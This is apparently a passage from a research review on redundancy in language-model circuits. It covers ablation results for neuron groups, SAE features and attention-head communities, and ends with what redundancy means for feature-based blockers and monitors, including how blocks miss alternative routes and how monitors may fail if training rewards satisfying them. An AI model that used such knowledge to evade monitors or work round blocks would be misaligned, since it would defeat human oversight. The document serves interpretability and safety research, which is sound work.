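The six "an" neurons described earlier are a clear case of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 on/off combinations of these neurons on 100 prompts. They left the always-on neurons running and switched off all other MLP neurons in the same six layers. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from normal.

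| "an" neurons left running | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it alone has little effect, and two others can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to voters who have unequal influence but can partly replace one another.

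One group of seven neurons helps the model repeat names from earlier in a text, such as the filename "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The other six neurons were still running but did not make up for its loss.

But these runs had already removed most of the MLP neurons in the layers concerned, including any that might have served as backups, so the intact model might be less affected by losing the copying neuron. The evidence for the "an" group is stronger, because removing all six neurons from an otherwise intact model was just as damaging. The researchers didn't report how many connections the copying neuron has, so the result for that neuron isn't evidence that hubs are irreplaceable.

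### Overlapping effects in Geneformer

Kendiukhov tested combinations of features in the cell model Geneformer and concluded that its circuits are massively redundant. He measured how much each ablation changed later features, and calculated

ratio = effect of removing the features together / sum of the effects of removing each one alone

The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples. Suppose removing any one of three features has an effect of 1. Removing two together then has an effect of 0.74 × 2 = 1.48, and removing all three has an effect of 0.59 × 3 = 1.77. Removing the second feature adds 0.48 to the effect, and removing the third adds only 0.29.

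A ratio below 1 shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that one feature can replace another. If A feeds B, and B alone feeds the outcome, removing either stops the outcome and removing both has no further effect. The ratio is then 0.5, although each feature is a perfect chokepoint. Backups push the ratio above 1. If A and B can each produce the outcome alone, removing one has no effect and removing both stops it, so the ratio is infinite. For the "an" neurons, removing any one of the six adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence, while removing all six adds 4.50, so the ratio is roughly 75 or more.

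Geneformer's low ratios could come from chains of this kind, because each triple contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. Of the 5,000 effects on later features that Kendiukhov examined, only seven were larger than the sum of the separate effects. This is evidence against strong backup among these features, but he tested only eight triples. One triple, which combined features for DNA repair and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, lower than most of the triples whose features shared a function. The overlap may therefore have little to do with features doing the same job.

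### Name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations during the task about Mary and John. Some features were much more active when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of these features lowered the right answer's margin by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with that name and had almost no effect on other prompts.

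Ablating 15 of these features together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits. The model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time, the same rate as after ablating one. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways.

Removing all 15 features is a weaker test than it appears. The ten most selective features each correspond to a different name, so the test probably removes only one or two that matter for any given prompt. The 15 features also account for only 31% of the variation in the activations. The result shows that the model can work without these features, but not that it could lose 15 features relevant to the same prompt and still work. A stricter test would remove every feature that represents one name.

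In another experiment, Munigety reworded the prompts, and the average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The features still worked as detectors, separating the two sets of test prompts perfectly (AUC 1.00). This was an easy test, because the negative examples didn't contain the name. Even so, the result shows that a feature can remain useful for monitoring when blocking it has much less effect on the answer.

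The choice of features also depended on the names used to find them. For eight new names, the most active features were three that were not among the ten selected, so a monitor or blocker built from the original ten could have missed the new names.

### Communities of attention heads

Blocking a whole group of units leaves the model fewer ways to work round the block. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looked for groups of heads whose attention tends to become focused on the same inputs, then compared ablating each group with ablating five random groups of the same size. In OLMo 1B, ablating one group of ten heads lowered next-token accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the prediction error by 1.44 nats. Ablating random groups slightly lowered the error.

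In Pythia 1B, removing a group of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the prediction error by only 0.05 nats. Xu interprets the gap as a sign that later parts of the model rebuild what was lost. A simpler explanation is that the competing tokens' logits also fell. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the two figures imply that the competing tokens' logits fell by nearly as much as the correct token's. The gap is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, though the heads do matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

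The same method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Removing the chosen group of 22 heads improved predictions more than removing random groups did, so heads that are active together don't necessarily do anything useful together.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped attention heads by their connections instead of their activity. He used GPT-2 small's weights to calculate how closely the directions each head writes to align with the directions later heads read from, then divided the resulting graph into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads already known to copy repeated text. To measure copying, he gave the model 128 random tokens, repeated them, and recorded how much better it predicted the second set.

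| Heads with their output frozen at its average | Share of the copying improvement lost |
|---|---|
| The five known copying heads | 60.8% |
| The community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| Random groups of 30, matched by layer | 1.9% (median) |

The other 25 heads have almost no effect individually, but they help keep much of the copying going when the five specialist heads are gone. This is good evidence that a map of connections can identify a set of units to block, although Wang selected this community because he already knew what it did. He used the map to find a densely linked group, not to pick the heads with the most connections.

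He also tried blocking directions in the residual stream, which affects every unit that reads or writes along them. He took the ten directions most widely shared by the model's heads and its input and output matrices, and chose the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting these two from GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the copying improvement but raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. In Pythia-6.9B, the same procedure removed 89.5% and raised the error by 8.6 nats, enough to ruin the model. Deleting random directions did almost nothing. The two directions resemble hubs, since so many components use them, and blocking them overcomes redundancy but also severely damages the model's wider performance.

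### What redundancy means for a blocker and a monitor

To prevent a behaviour, a blocker has to close every route that can produce it alone. With five such routes and an independent 90% chance of closing each, it closes them all only 59% of the time. Even a vertex cut can miss routes that the measured graph leaves out, so engineers need to check the model's output after the intervention, not just confirm that the blocked feature is inactive. Testing every combination of blocked and unblocked components takes 64 runs for six neurons but more than a billion for a community of 30 heads.

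Nobody has compared how well models compensate for losing hubs with how well they compensate for losing less connected features. Researchers could test this on the matched pairs of features suggested earlier for steering. They would ablate each feature twice, first holding the later components at their normal values and then letting them respond. The difference in damage between the two runs is the amount repaired. If the model repaired less of the damage from losing hubs, that would be a reason to choose hubs when blocking features.

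A monitor can benefit from redundancy because it can read several features at once. Suppose each of five features is active on 60% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. An alarm that requires at least two to be active catches about 91% of harmful inputs and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which is better on both counts than any one feature. If the five are exact copies, they are always active together and the extra four add nothing. Real features that share a job probably fall in between.

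Blocking a feature also makes it useless for monitoring, because a feature held at zero can't show whether the model is still attempting the behaviour. A monitor that checks whether the block has worked should read other features, preferably later ones where alternative routes to the behaviour might meet. A monitor may also become unreliable if training rewards the model for satisfying it.
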